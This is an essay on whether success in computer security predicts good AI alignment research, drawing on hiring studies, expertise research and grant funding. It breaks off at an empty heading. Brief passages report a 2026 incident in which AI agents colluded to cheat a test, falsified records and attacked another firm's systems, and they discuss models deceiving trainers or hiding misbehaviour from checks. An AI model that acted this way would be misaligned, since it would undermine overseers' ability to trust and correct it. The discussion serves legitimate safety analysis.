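A commenter on LessWrong concludes that people in alignment have picked up the same bias. The commenter cites two experiments on whether a harmful pattern could take hold inside a training process and perpetuate itself. The pattern did so in one experiment and disappeared in the other, which was more realistic. The commenter says the first almost certainly got more attention. That is a guess, though the incentive does exist.

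The security profession rewards alarm, but this seems a better reason to discount security experts' estimates of danger than to doubt their ability to find flaws. When a company hires someone to test its safeguards, the tester's excessive pessimism does little harm as long as the tester has to demonstrate each flaw. An official who asks the same person how likely a catastrophe is should take the profession's incentives into account.

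### "Legible geniuses"

Yudkowsky might be expected to welcome security experts into alignment. Item 40 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, is much less welcoming. It is about people with "nice legible accomplishments" in fields where anyone can quickly see which results are good. He doubts that paying them $5 million each would produce great alignment work, and gives three reasons:

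- They might not do equally great work without quick feedback.
- They chose a field in which others would recognise their genius, which may not be where humanity most needed it.
- They probably lack the unusual abilities that alignment requires, simply because those abilities are rare.

He concedes that really talented people are more likely to make a core contribution than "a random bloke off the street", especially if they are young, interested and have done the reading. He would have more hope, though not much, in promising large rewards for good work after it is done.

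The argument from rarity is compatible with the concession. Suppose, for illustration, that one technically trained person in 1,000 has the necessary ability, and that it is 20 times as common among recognised geniuses. Then one genius in 50 has it. A funder who paid each genius $5 million would spend about $250 million for every person with the ability, and would still have to identify that person. Yudkowsky thinks funders can't do this without his help, which is the design paradox again.

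The argument about choosing a legible field concerns motives more than ability. It is much weaker when applied to a security researcher who has already left a successful career to work on alignment, because that person has chosen the less legible field. It is somewhat stronger if a very large salary persuaded them to move.

Yudkowsky's own position also contains a tension. In item 39 he says that the ability to notice fatal difficulties without prompting is probably related to security mindset. A good security researcher is therefore more likely than most people to have this ability, but is also a clear example of someone who made their name on problems with quick feedback. How much that should count against them depends on whether skill learned with feedback still works on problems that lack it.

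### What kinds of work produce experts?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein addressed part of this question in 2009. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied people, such as fire commanders, whose quick judgements were remarkably good. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment contains learnable regularities and the expert has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses caring for premature babies sometimes recognise an infection before blood tests detect it. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do not reliably develop such skill, however long they practise.

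James Shanteau compared professions in 1992. He listed livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those who perform badly. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists because they did well at some parts of their job and badly at others. Experts tended to do well when they judged things instead of people's behaviour, when the thing they judged stayed the same, when they faced similar problems repeatedly and received feedback, and when they could break a problem into parts.

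Breaking into computer systems satisfies most of these conditions. The attacker learns within minutes whether an attack worked, can try hundreds of variations, and can study one component at a time. Defending a system satisfies fewer of them, because the defender has to predict the behaviour of attackers who keep changing their methods. Predicting what a superintelligence would do satisfies almost none, because it also involves predicting behaviour, and nobody has seen a case or received any feedback.

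Kahneman and Klein also warned that experts at one task may feel just as confident about a related task at which they have no skill. A security researcher with excellent intuitions about software could easily make this mistake about superintelligence. So could someone who has worked on alignment for 20 years, since they have had no feedback on superintelligence either. The psychology research therefore gives outsiders a reason to distrust everyone's intuitions about superintelligence, including Yudkowsky's, and no particular reason to prefer the alignment researcher's to the security researcher's.

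It also doesn't show that people who excel with quick feedback do worse than others without it. Item 40 says only that they might. Kahneman and Klein were writing about fast, intuitive judgements, whereas much research is slow and deliberate, with time to write an argument down and ask others to criticise it.

### Which alignment research lacks feedback?

The objection about feedback applies to only part of alignment research. In a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could take over this research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts alignment work by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a score, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In normal science, they run experiments and argue about what the results mean, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. Conceptual research has neither a score nor a decisive experiment, so people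 reach a view by thinking and arguing, without ever getting to see the answer.

Carlsmith considers much present alignment research normal science. He expects it to be about as hard to evaluate as biology or neuroscience, where people have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. Conceptual alignment research includes identifying threats that nobody can yet test for, criticising plans for far more capable systems, and combining evidence into an overall argument that a system is safe. He thinks people have a weak record of evaluating such work, as the persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest.

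A dispute that Pope discusses is a good example of the conceptual kind. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training AI systems to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then rewarding more intelligent systems for producing it. Yudkowsky objected that such a system might fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that Hibbard's plan would work, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky's objection refutes it, because the objection assumes that a capable system will try to maximise its reward, and Pope thinks training doesn't generally produce systems like that. A security researcher who claims to have broken a program can test the claim by running the attack, but neither Pope nor Yudkowsky has a comparable test.

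An employer who wants someone to measure and reduce cheating in today's models can therefore mostly ignore the objection about feedback, since the new employee will get plenty of it, but the objection still matters to a funder choosing among theories of how to align a superintelligence. Researchers disagree about how much of the field resembles each case. Carlsmith has met people who think conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters and others who think it is basically irrelevant. He expects a safe superintelligence to require more of it, but he is cautiously optimistic that experiments will be most of what it takes to reach an earlier goal, an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts.

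Researchers can also now test, on real models, some ideas about models deceiving their trainers that were once purely theoretical. If this continues, more of alignment will resemble the work that security researchers already do well. But whatever remains untestable when someone first builds a dangerously capable system could still be what matters most, and Yudkowsky thinks there will be no second try.

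### Patching problems as they appear

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, thinks it isn't worth working in advance on alignment problems that can't be tested. His *AI Alignment is the Default* compares alignment to aviation safety, where he says nobody has a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections for it, and engineers also test, monitor and build in spare parts to find problems before anyone dies. Nobody is working on how to stop flying saucers from crashing, and if someone invents one, engineers will make it safe with the same methods. Decker also points out that people on LessWrong in the 2000s imagined AI as a program that somebody would write, and did not foresee systems that learn from data.

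Decker was criticising *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the AI to research alignment. A commenter objected that the researchers would be studying real systems trained by the same methods as later ones, not theorising about flying saucers. Even so, if Decker is right that patching will be enough, alignment researchers will have feedback throughout, and people who are good at finding and repairing faults should be good at alignment.

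Scott Alexander replied in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, by asking whether Decker's plan would work on Decker. He imagines Decker enslaved in Hell by slow, dim-witted demons, who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. Decker soon stops doing either. The demons then decide to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. When he asks how they will prevent a revolt, they explain that beating has solved every problem so far, and that they can only learn to control strong slaves by experimenting on strong slaves. He asks whether the slaves might obey while weak and rebel once strong. A demon beats him for the thought and treats the question as settled.

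The parable would not apply to AI systems if they fail as aeroplanes do, through faults that nothing is trying to hide. Alexander thinks an incident in the summer of 2026 shows otherwise. Many AI agents that OpenAI was testing, which had already been through ordinary alignment training, cooperated to cheat on a test, falsified some of their records and attacked another company's systems. In a footnote, he cites research suggesting that misbehaviour learned from this kind of training does not immediately spread to other situations, and says that this slightly weakens the incident as evidence. He concludes that people should treat AI as something between an aeroplane and a human being.

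In the case Alexander fears, feedback would mislead researchers, which is worse than having none. Kahneman and Klein give an example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. He was usually right, because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself. Similarly, researchers who punish each lie they catch might see the number of detected lies fall and become more confident in their method, while the model was learning to lie more carefully.

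Security experience is useful here as a warning about patching. In elspood's story, the website staff had a filter that stopped every attack they knew about, yet it failed every year. Someone with a security background would probably ask whether a repair had removed the cause of a behaviour or only the examples researchers had seen. Aviation engineers have less reason to develop this suspicion, because metal fatigue does not change in response to inspections.

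### Do benchmark scores predict real work?

AI models provide a rough parallel to the worry that success on easily graded tasks might not carry over to other work. Researchers can easily give many models the same benchmarks and then the same job, as those at Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress, did with their own jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically for them. Epoch therefore gave six models 11 tasks from its ordinary work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and graded the results by the standard it expects of its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, although GPT-6 Astra was ahead on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

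In November 2026 Epoch published results for six more models, including the two models' successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index. A high benchmark score was not enough for this work, which Hong and colleagues point out also requires a model to gather context and use tools.

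The comparison with people is loose, because Epoch's tasks come from one organisation and a developer can train a model for a benchmark more directly than a security researcher can prepare for real attackers. Despite these results, the index could still separate strong models from weak ones, even if it fails to separate two strong ones. Similarly, security records may help an employer decide which alignment candidates to interview but be little help in choosing between two whose records are both excellent.

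## What do hiring studies say about carrying a record into a new job?

For decades, psychologists have studied how strongly selection measures, such as interview scores or years of experience, correlate with later job performance. This correlation is called predictive validity, and it would be 1 for a measure that predicted performance perfectly and 0 for one that was no help. Nobody seems to have calculated it for security records and alignment research, so an outsider has to reason from studies of other jobs.

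### How well do ordinary hiring measures work?

The observed correlation is usually too low, partly because researchers often measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors disagree. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. If that correlation is 0.60, an observed correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32.

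The other reason is range restriction. Employers turn away people who do badly on the measure, so employees' scores are closer together than applicants' scores were, and small differences in score predict less. Height says little about which professional basketball player is best, because they are all tall. Researchers correct for this with the formula

R = Ur ÷ √(1 + (U² − 1)r²)

Here r is the correlation among employees, R is the estimate for applicants, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. If U is 1.5, a correlation of 0.32 among employees gives an estimate of 0.45 for applicants.

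In 1998 the psychologists Schmidt and Hunter published a summary of corrected figures that became a standard reference. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that many of those figures were too high. The correction depends on U, the spread of applicants' scores divided by the spread of scores among those hired. Researchers can calculate U only if they have applicants' scores, which usually means that an employer tested applicants, hired some and followed them up. In about 80% of studies, researchers had instead tested existing employees who had been hired by some other route. Hiring had barely narrowed the range of these employees' scores, so their U was close to 1, but researchers had corrected their results using the larger U from the other studies.

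*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets the old and new estimates side by side. In a structured interview, every applicant gets the same job-related questions, and in a work sample the applicant does part of the job. The last column gives the range that should cover the true figure in 80% of settings.

| Measure | Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | Range across settings |
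|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

Some of the changes come from newer data and not from the correction. The estimate for cognitive ability may have fallen further. Schmidt and Hunter's figure rested on studies that are now at least 50 years old, mostly of manufacturing jobs. When Griebe and colleagues combined 113 studies from this century, they got 0.23. The psychologists Oh, Le and Roth replied to Sackett's team that range restriction can matter even among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues accept this for cases where the test correlates above 0.70 with the employer's original selection method and the employer hired no more than one applicant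 in ten, but they think such cases are too rare to affect the averages. A leading AI company might well be that selective, but it probably doesn't hire by any one method that closely resembles a security record.

The measures near the top of the revised list are specific to the job. Psychologists distinguish between samples, in which applicants do or describe the work itself, and signs, which measure a trait that should help with it. Sackett and colleagues found that samples predict job performance better on average. A history of breaking safeguards is a sample of the work if the job is to test a company's safeguards, but only a sign of general qualities such as persistence or care if the job is to work out what goals a superintelligence should have. However, a record covers years and a work sample perhaps an afternoon, so a long record in a related job could conceivably predict performance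 better than a short sample of the right job.

An employer also needs to know what a record adds to everything else in the application. Sackett and colleagues calculated that six common measures together would have a validity of 0.61. Leaving out cognitive ability, which has a validity of 0.31 by itself, lowers this only to 0.56 because the other measures already capture much of the same information. A security record probably overlaps in the same way with interviews and published papers.

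### Years of experience

In one analysis, more than 80% of online job advertisements required or preferred experience. *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples to test how well experience gained before joining an organisation predicts outcomes there. Experience correlated at 0.06 with job performance (across nearly 12,000 people), at 0.11 with performance in training, and at 0.00 with whether people left. Counting only experience in relevant tasks, jobs or occupations raised the correlation with job performance to just 0.07.

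So an employer who asks only for five years in computer security will learn very little about how well applicants will do. The same does not follow for a record of success. In an article for LSE Business Review, Van Iddekinge and his co-authors explain that most of the measures count experience but don't cover how well anyone did the earlier job. On such a measure, someone who spent ten years writing filters that never worked would score higher than someone who broke a dozen well-known defences in two years. They also suggest that jobs with the same title can differ a great deal between organisations, a problem that would affect a record of success too.

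Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that experience predicted job performance somewhat better when people had just started. Few studies tested this, but it's plausible that experienced people begin with an advantage and the others catch up. That early advantage would matter more to an AI company that needs someone for a three-month test of its safeguards than to one hiring for the next ten years.

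### Stars who changed firms

Share analysts at investment banks ought to carry their records into a new job easily, because the new employer wants the same work from them. Analysts who move usually cover the same industry for the same clients and often stay in New York. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 American banks from 1988 to 1996. They defined stars as analysts on the annual list in *Institutional Investor*, a magazine that asks money managers to score analysts on criteria such as earnings estimates, choice of shares and written reports.

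Some 46% of the star analysts who changed banks did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank spent three days getting information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. Yet 85% of the people interviewed on Wall Street thought that an analyst's performance didn't depend on the bank.

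Stars' performance fell most when they left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. *Can They Take It With Them?*, a 2008 paper by Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Nanda, found that stars who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years, and that those who moved to a more capable firm or took teammates with them had no significant decline.

Some decline was likely wherever the analysts went, because people reach the top of a ranking partly through luck, which tends not to last. But that alone would not explain why the decline was larger at smaller banks. Analysts who were already slipping may have been the ones who moved to smaller banks, or money managers may have given higher scores to analysts from famous banks. The most natural explanation is still that the analysts' former banks had contributed to their performance. Security work also depends on an employer's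 resources. An engineer who leaves Gmail loses access to the mail that trained its filter, and a jailbreak researcher who leaves an AI company may lose access to its unreleased models.

Despite these figures, the rankings could still be useful to an employer. James Cunningham was the top specialty chemicals analyst from 1983 to 1986 and dropped to third when he changed banks. Third place was still very good, because the magazine lists only four analysts for each industry, and in 1996 fewer than 5% of analysts were on the list. A bank that wanted a good analyst would have been right to trust his record, though one that paid for the best would have been disappointed. Groysberg and colleagues warn against generalising too far from a single profession.

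### Top salespeople who became managers

The analysts did the same job for a new employer, whereas a security researcher who moves into alignment takes on a different job, like a salesperson who becomes a sales manager. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, of whom 1,553 became managers. The Peter Principle is the idea that firms promote people for being good at their present job even when others would be better at the next one.

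The researchers judged managers by whether the same subordinates sold more under them than under other managers, so inheriting a strong team didn't help. Workers who sold twice as much as comparable colleagues were 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But when one new manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, each subordinate sold about 6% less under the stronger seller. The 6% estimate is rough, with a standard error about half its size.

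This comparison can mislead because it includes only people who got promoted. A mediocre seller who gets promoted has usually impressed the firm in some other way, perhaps by being good with people. So among those promoted, weak sellers could make better managers than strong sellers, even if better sellers tend to be better managers across the whole sales force.

Benson and colleagues dealt with this by looking at borderline cases. When a firm promotes unusually many people in a month, the extra ones are those it would otherwise have passed over. If firms applied the same standard to everyone, these borderline managers should be about equally good however much they had sold. Instead, those from the bottom third of sellers did best as managers and those from the top third did worst, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Firms had evidently accepted less management promise from people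 who sold a lot. Benson and colleagues estimate that managers would have been 30% better on average if firms had chosen them only for their expected ability to manage. Promoting strong sellers may still have been reasonable, since the hope of promotion also makes people sell harder.

The result shows how an employer can misuse a good record. It doesn't establish that great sellers lack the talent to manage, though it is often told that way. Suppose an AI company hires people who have either an outstanding security record or outstanding alignment papers. The security stars on its staff will tend to have weaker alignment papers than their colleagues, and may well do worse alignment work, even if skill at security helps. A visitor who compared the staff could wrongly conclude that skill at security is a handicap. The company's mistake would be to expect less of the security stars in other respects.

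How widely workers shared credit for their sales may have been more informative than how much they sold. Those who had shared credit with more colleagues seemed to make better managers, yet firms were less likely to promote them. This result was no longer statistically significant when Benson and colleagues limited it to borderline cases. Still, it suggests that an employer should look at how a security researcher got results as well as how many they got. Someone who helped others find flaws, or who reported honestly when a defence failed, may have shown something more useful for alignment than the person with the longest list of successful attacks.

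### How far does the skill have to travel?

At the start of the twentieth century, the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two have identical elements, which psychologists took to mean specific facts and skills. For example, the National Research Council's *How People Learn* (2000) says that writing letters of the alphabet helps a child to write words. Carrying a skill over to a very similar task is called near transfer, and applying school subjects to life outside school is a standard case of far transfer. Transfer can also be negative, when experience with one task makes someone worse at another. Pope's complaint that security makes people too pessimistic about machine learning is, in effect, a claim of negative transfer.

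*Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, calls transfer "notoriously difficult" and says that students often know the relevant material but don't realise that it applies in a new context. In 1988 the anthropologist Jean Lave found that educated adults comparing prices in shops did not use the arithmetic they had learned at school, and argued that school learning doesn't transfer to everyday life. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* objects that this counts as failure only if transfer is defined too narrowly, as repeating the same procedure in a new place. The shoppers might have had a good method of their own. By the same reasoning, a security researcher who uses none of their old techniques in alignment might still learn the new subject faster than other people, and a test in the first week would not show this.

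Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), blamed a century of inconclusive argument on researchers who compared unlike cases. They thought it misguided to look for one average figure for far transfer, and proposed nine dimensions on which two tasks can be near or far. Three are about what a person carries over:

- whether the skill is a specific procedure or a general principle
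- whether the person is supposed to become faster, more accurate or different in approach
- whether the person has to notice unprompted that the skill applies.

The other six are about the setting: the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task, whether people do it alone or together, and whether they do it in writing, in speech or by hand.

Several of these make little difference here, because people in security and alignment mostly work in teams at computers, writing code and papers. The table covers four that do separate the three kinds of security work, and compares each kind with alignment research on today's language models. Nobody has measured these distances, so the entries are judgements about what the work involves.

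| Dimension | Jailbreak defence | Malware detection | Spam filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | Near: the same models and often the same training methods | Far: mainly software and operating systems, with some machine learning | Fairly far: text and machine learning, but with much simpler goals |
| Type of skill | Partly general: finding behaviour that nobody intended | Partly general: catching programs that behave well only during tests | Mostly specific: sorting messages into categories that users already understand |
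| Noticing that the skill applies | Easy: both kinds of work involve the same systems | Hard: someone has to see that a model might act like malware | Hard: few alignment problems look like an inbox |
| Purpose | Fairly near: controlling what a model does | Far: keeping out other people's programs | Far: keeping out other people's messages |

Jailbreak defence is clearly the closest of the three to alignment. Malware analysis is harder to place. A malware analyst knows less about language models than a jailbreak researcher does, but has spent years studying programs that hide what they do when someone is watching, and many alignment researchers now worry about the same behaviour in models. An employer can also help by pointing out this resemblance to the analyst. Spam filtering has less to offer, because a spam engineer knows a good deal about opponents who adapt but has rarely had to ask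 whether the filter itself was trying to deceive anyone.

If the new job is research on a superintelligence, all three are much further from it, both in field of knowledge and in how long it would take to find out whether the skill had helped.

### People who are right about many things

Identical elements can't fully explain why success at one task predicts success at another, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists use the term "general factor of intelligence" for what the tests share. If alignment also draws on it, success at almost any hard problem is some evidence of promise. Sackett and colleagues note that cognitive ability has long been a very strong predictor of how well people learn, though nobody had yet rechecked those figures for the error in the range correction. The finding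 is relevant to security researchers moving into alignment because they have to learn a new field.

In *The General Factor Of Correctness*, an essay on his earlier blog, Scott Alexander asks whether judgement works the same way. People once thought the Clovis culture was the first in the Americas, and the idea that others had arrived earlier seemed eccentric until evidence for it accumulated. Alexander asks, half seriously, whether economists who believed it while it was still unpopular should now be trusted a little more on economics. If so, a researcher who repeatedly predicted correctly which defences would fail deserves a little more trust about alignment, even if security and alignment have nothing in common.

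Alexander sees several ways such a factor could appear without being interesting. People can be right about most things by agreeing with experts, so he would count only the cases where they disagreed with experts. In security, this rule would give most credit to someone who doubted a defence that reviewers had accepted, and little to someone who called an obviously weak filter weak. The factor might also simply be intelligence or education, which an employer can see in other ways.

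He also suspects that much of the correlation comes from people at the bottom of the scale. He imagines two amateur websites that seem equally competent but predict opposite election results. If readers learned that one author was a Young Earth Creationist, many would lean towards the other site, but learning that an author accepts the ordinary age of the Earth would hardly impress anyone. Security records may be similar. An alignment researcher who has repeatedly announced unbreakable defences that others broke within a week has given outsiders good reason for caution, but a clean record may be much weaker evidence that a researcher is exceptional.

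Alexander's best evidence is the Good Judgment Project, in which a few thousand ordinary people estimated the probability of world events, such as North Korea launching a new kind of missile. A small group, including a pharmacist who said she knew little about international affairs, consistently beat the rest by more than chance would explain. The group reportedly did up to 30% better than CIA analysts who had classified information. But all the questions were about international affairs, and Alexander says he would like to see how the same people did on sport, industry or the climate. His other figures come from a survey of LessWrong readers, in which he roughly measured calibration, meaning how well people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Its correlations with their opinions on several political and scientific questions were only between 0.06 and 0.13.

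A commenter on the essay pointed out that people can be right for bad reasons. Aristotle supposed there was a continent around the South Pole. The explorer Matthew Flinders dismissed the idea in 1814, after many voyages south had failed to find one. Flinders was wrong, but he arguably had better grounds than Aristotle. A single correct prediction about AI could also be right for bad reasons. In security, a researcher can make and test dozens of predictions, so luck is a much less likely explanation for a good record.

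If a general factor exists, it is evidently too weak to make the most accomplished people agree, since Hinton and LeCun do not. It could still make a security record slightly useful for any job that requires good judgement. But it would do the same for a record in medicine or engineering, so it gives an employer no particular reason to prefer security.

### The figure that nobody has

None of these researchers studied people doing alignment research, and the figures for other jobs vary too much to apply to it with confidence. Even for structured interviews, the best measure in the table, validity falls between 0.18 and 0.66 in most settings. The studies also test how well each measure predicts overall job performance, whereas a funder of alignment research may be hoping for one important idea from someone otherwise unremarkable.

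To calculate the missing figure, someone would first need to score the quality of each person's alignment work, most obviously by asking supervisors. Supervisors' ratings are imperfect even in ordinary jobs, with a reliability of about 0.61 for non-managers and 0.46 for managers. The usual correction can account for disagreement among raters, but not for a mistake they all share. If everyone senior at a laboratory wrongly believes in the same approach, their ratings will agree, and the resulting correlation will show only how well a security record predicts their approval.

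Sample size is also a problem. If the true correlation between security results and success in alignment were 0.2, a study would need about 190 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Few alignment teams have nearly that many, so several employers would have to pool their data. They could do this now for work on present-day models. Each employer would record recruits' security results on arrival, and judges who hadn't seen those results would later score the recruits' success at, say, reducing cheating by models. This wouldn't work for research on superintelligence, because the judges would have no results to score.

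## What happens when funders reward visible success?

Funders have to choose whom to support before anyone has measured how well success on security problems predicts success in alignment. They usually choose before there is any work to judge, and applicants' past successes are often the easiest thing to compare. Medical research has decades of data on how such choices turn out. Funders also affect the people they judge, because researchers who know what wins grants can change what they work on.

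### Does a good record predict good research?

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, panels of scientists score each application. The NIH turns the scores into percentiles, where 0 is best, and mostly funds applications in that order until the money runs out. Reviewers see the applicant's record as well as the plan, so a good score might only reflect the applicant's past success.

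In 2015 two economists compared reviewers' scores with later citations for 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants scored by the same panel in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) went with 19.6% fewer citations to the resulting papers. The difference fell to 15.2% when the economists compared only applicants with similar publications and citations, and to 14.8% when they also accounted for degrees, earlier grants and institutions. Applicants' records therefore explained about a quarter of the link between scores and citations. Most of the rest presumably came from what reviewers learned by reading the proposals, and a funder who looked only at records would have missed it.

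In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In a random pair of grants, one from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time. Of 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 334 produced no citations.

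Both analyses can be right. The average grant led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574, so a difference of 15%, or about 43 citations, is clear across thousands of grants but does little to predict how any one of them will do. Fang and colleagues also looked at a narrower range of scores, which weakens a correlation. But a funder choosing among good applications faces that same narrow range. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers pick the best 20% of applications and then fund some of those at random, as New Zealand's Health Research Council already did in one programme. An alignment funder could similarly use security records to decide which applicants enter the draw, but not to choose among them.

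Even that may be too much to expect from a security record. The NIH's reviewers judged people on earlier work in the same field, and they were experts in it. The studies also measure success mainly by citations, which is a problem if a whole field might be citing the wrong work.

### Choosing people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, relies more openly on track records. Its jury looks for scientists who have published an important paper without their former mentor, and it treats NIH funding as a sign that someone can run a laboratory. The scientists it appoints get about five years of support, usually renewed at least once, and can drop a project that isn't working. The first review is lenient, and anyone who loses the appointment gets two more years of funding while they look for another funder. An NIH grant pays for a specific project,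 and its renewal depends much more on results than renewal at HHMI does.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still needed grants from the NIH or elsewhere. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists. The HHMI scientists later published 39% more papers than the prize winners and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more "flops", papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

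Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that HHMI scientists took more risks, and didn't simply have more talent. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since publishing 39% more papers would tend to produce more flops anyway. Their better evidence is that the HHMI scientists moved into newer topics after their appointment. They also had more money, and HHMI didn't choose them at random, so the study can't establish exactly how much the freedom contributed.

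The paper opens with a case that shows why freedom might matter. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work and urged him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, even though, by his account, failure would have ended his NIH funding. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

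An alignment funder could treat an outstanding security record the way HHMI treats an outstanding paper, as a reason to fund someone for five years without demanding quick results. That would remove much of the pressure to keep producing visible successes. But HHMI appoints biologists to do biology, whereas the alignment funder would be relying on security skill to carry over to alignment. If it didn't, a lenient funder would be slow to notice.

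### How one success becomes several

Dutch scientists who recently finished a doctorate can compete for an early-career grant of €250,000, which goes to everyone who scores above a certain line. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares applicants just above the line with applicants just below it, whose scores were so similar that winning was nearly a matter of luck.

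Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 that excludes the first grant. About 26% of the winners won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers, and 28% became full professors, compared with 19%. Yet the winners did not gain an advantage in publications or citations.

Part of the gap arose because losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant (40% did, compared with 59% of winners). Losers who applied also succeeded less often, at a rate of about 25%, compared with 44% for winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won, which would have closed less than a third of the gap. Later reviewers may also have been impressed by the first grant, or the money may have helped winners write better proposals.

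The Dutch case may be extreme. Other researchers repeated the comparison for 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. They found that 20% of narrow winners got a later grant, compared with 18% of narrow losers. The winners' advantage seemed to come mainly from applying more often, and the researchers found no consistent sign that reviewers favoured previous winners.

Early failure can mislead a funder too. Among people who later apply again, narrow losers tend to have more citations by then than narrow winners. *Early-career setback and future career impact* discusses the possibility that failure teaches people something or drives out the less determined. The researchers who studied the 14 programmes found the same pattern but suspect a simpler cause: losers may apply again mainly when their work is going well. As with the promoted salespeople, the comparison leaves out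 everyone who dropped out.

In alignment, someone might win a fellowship because of an impressive jailbreak, a grant because of the fellowship, and a seat on an advisory panel because of both. An official reading their CV would see four successes, but the last three add little evidence if the people who awarded them were relying on the first. Likewise, in Goldman's example, a guru's hundred followers add little support for his views if they hold those views only because he does. The official can partly correct for this double counting by asking what each award was based on.

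### Working on what will show

A track record becomes weaker evidence once people know funders reward it. Suppose that 60% of people who are good at alignment have published a jailbreak, compared with 20% of other applicants. A funder who sees a published jailbreak should triple the odds that the applicant is good at alignment. If the funder then announces that jailbreaks will help an application, the shares might rise to 90% and 60%, and the same jailbreak would raise the odds by only half. Many people would also have spent months on jailbreaks instead of other work.

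In item 38 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that almost everyone in AI safety is tackling problems "on which they can appear to succeed". He thinks that because they can publish a paper claiming success and get funded, they have no reason to try something harder and more unpleasant at which they would probably fail. He adds that the field cannot recognise real progress, and that a billion dollars of funding would produce mostly noise.

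Item 38 offers no evidence about anyone's motives, and researchers can reasonably choose problems they can solve because they learn something from solving them. It also leaves funders without an alternative, because if nobody can recognise real progress, they have nothing better to reward than visible success. But the incentive exists even if nobody is cynical. If funders renew the grants of people who have results, in ten years the field will consist largely of people who happened to choose problems that yield results.

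Medical reviewers seem to favour familiar ideas slightly. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues had 142 medical researchers score 150 randomly assigned grant proposals. A proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point to the averaging of scores, since reviewers are less likely to agree about novel ideas. For example, a proposal that gets 7 out of 10 from all three reviewers beats one that gets 10, 9 and 1, even though a funder hoping for a breakthrough might prefer the second. However, the NIH scores in the 2015 analysis predicted the most-cited papers better than they predicted citations in general, so panels must recognise some exceptional work.

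### The jailbreak contest

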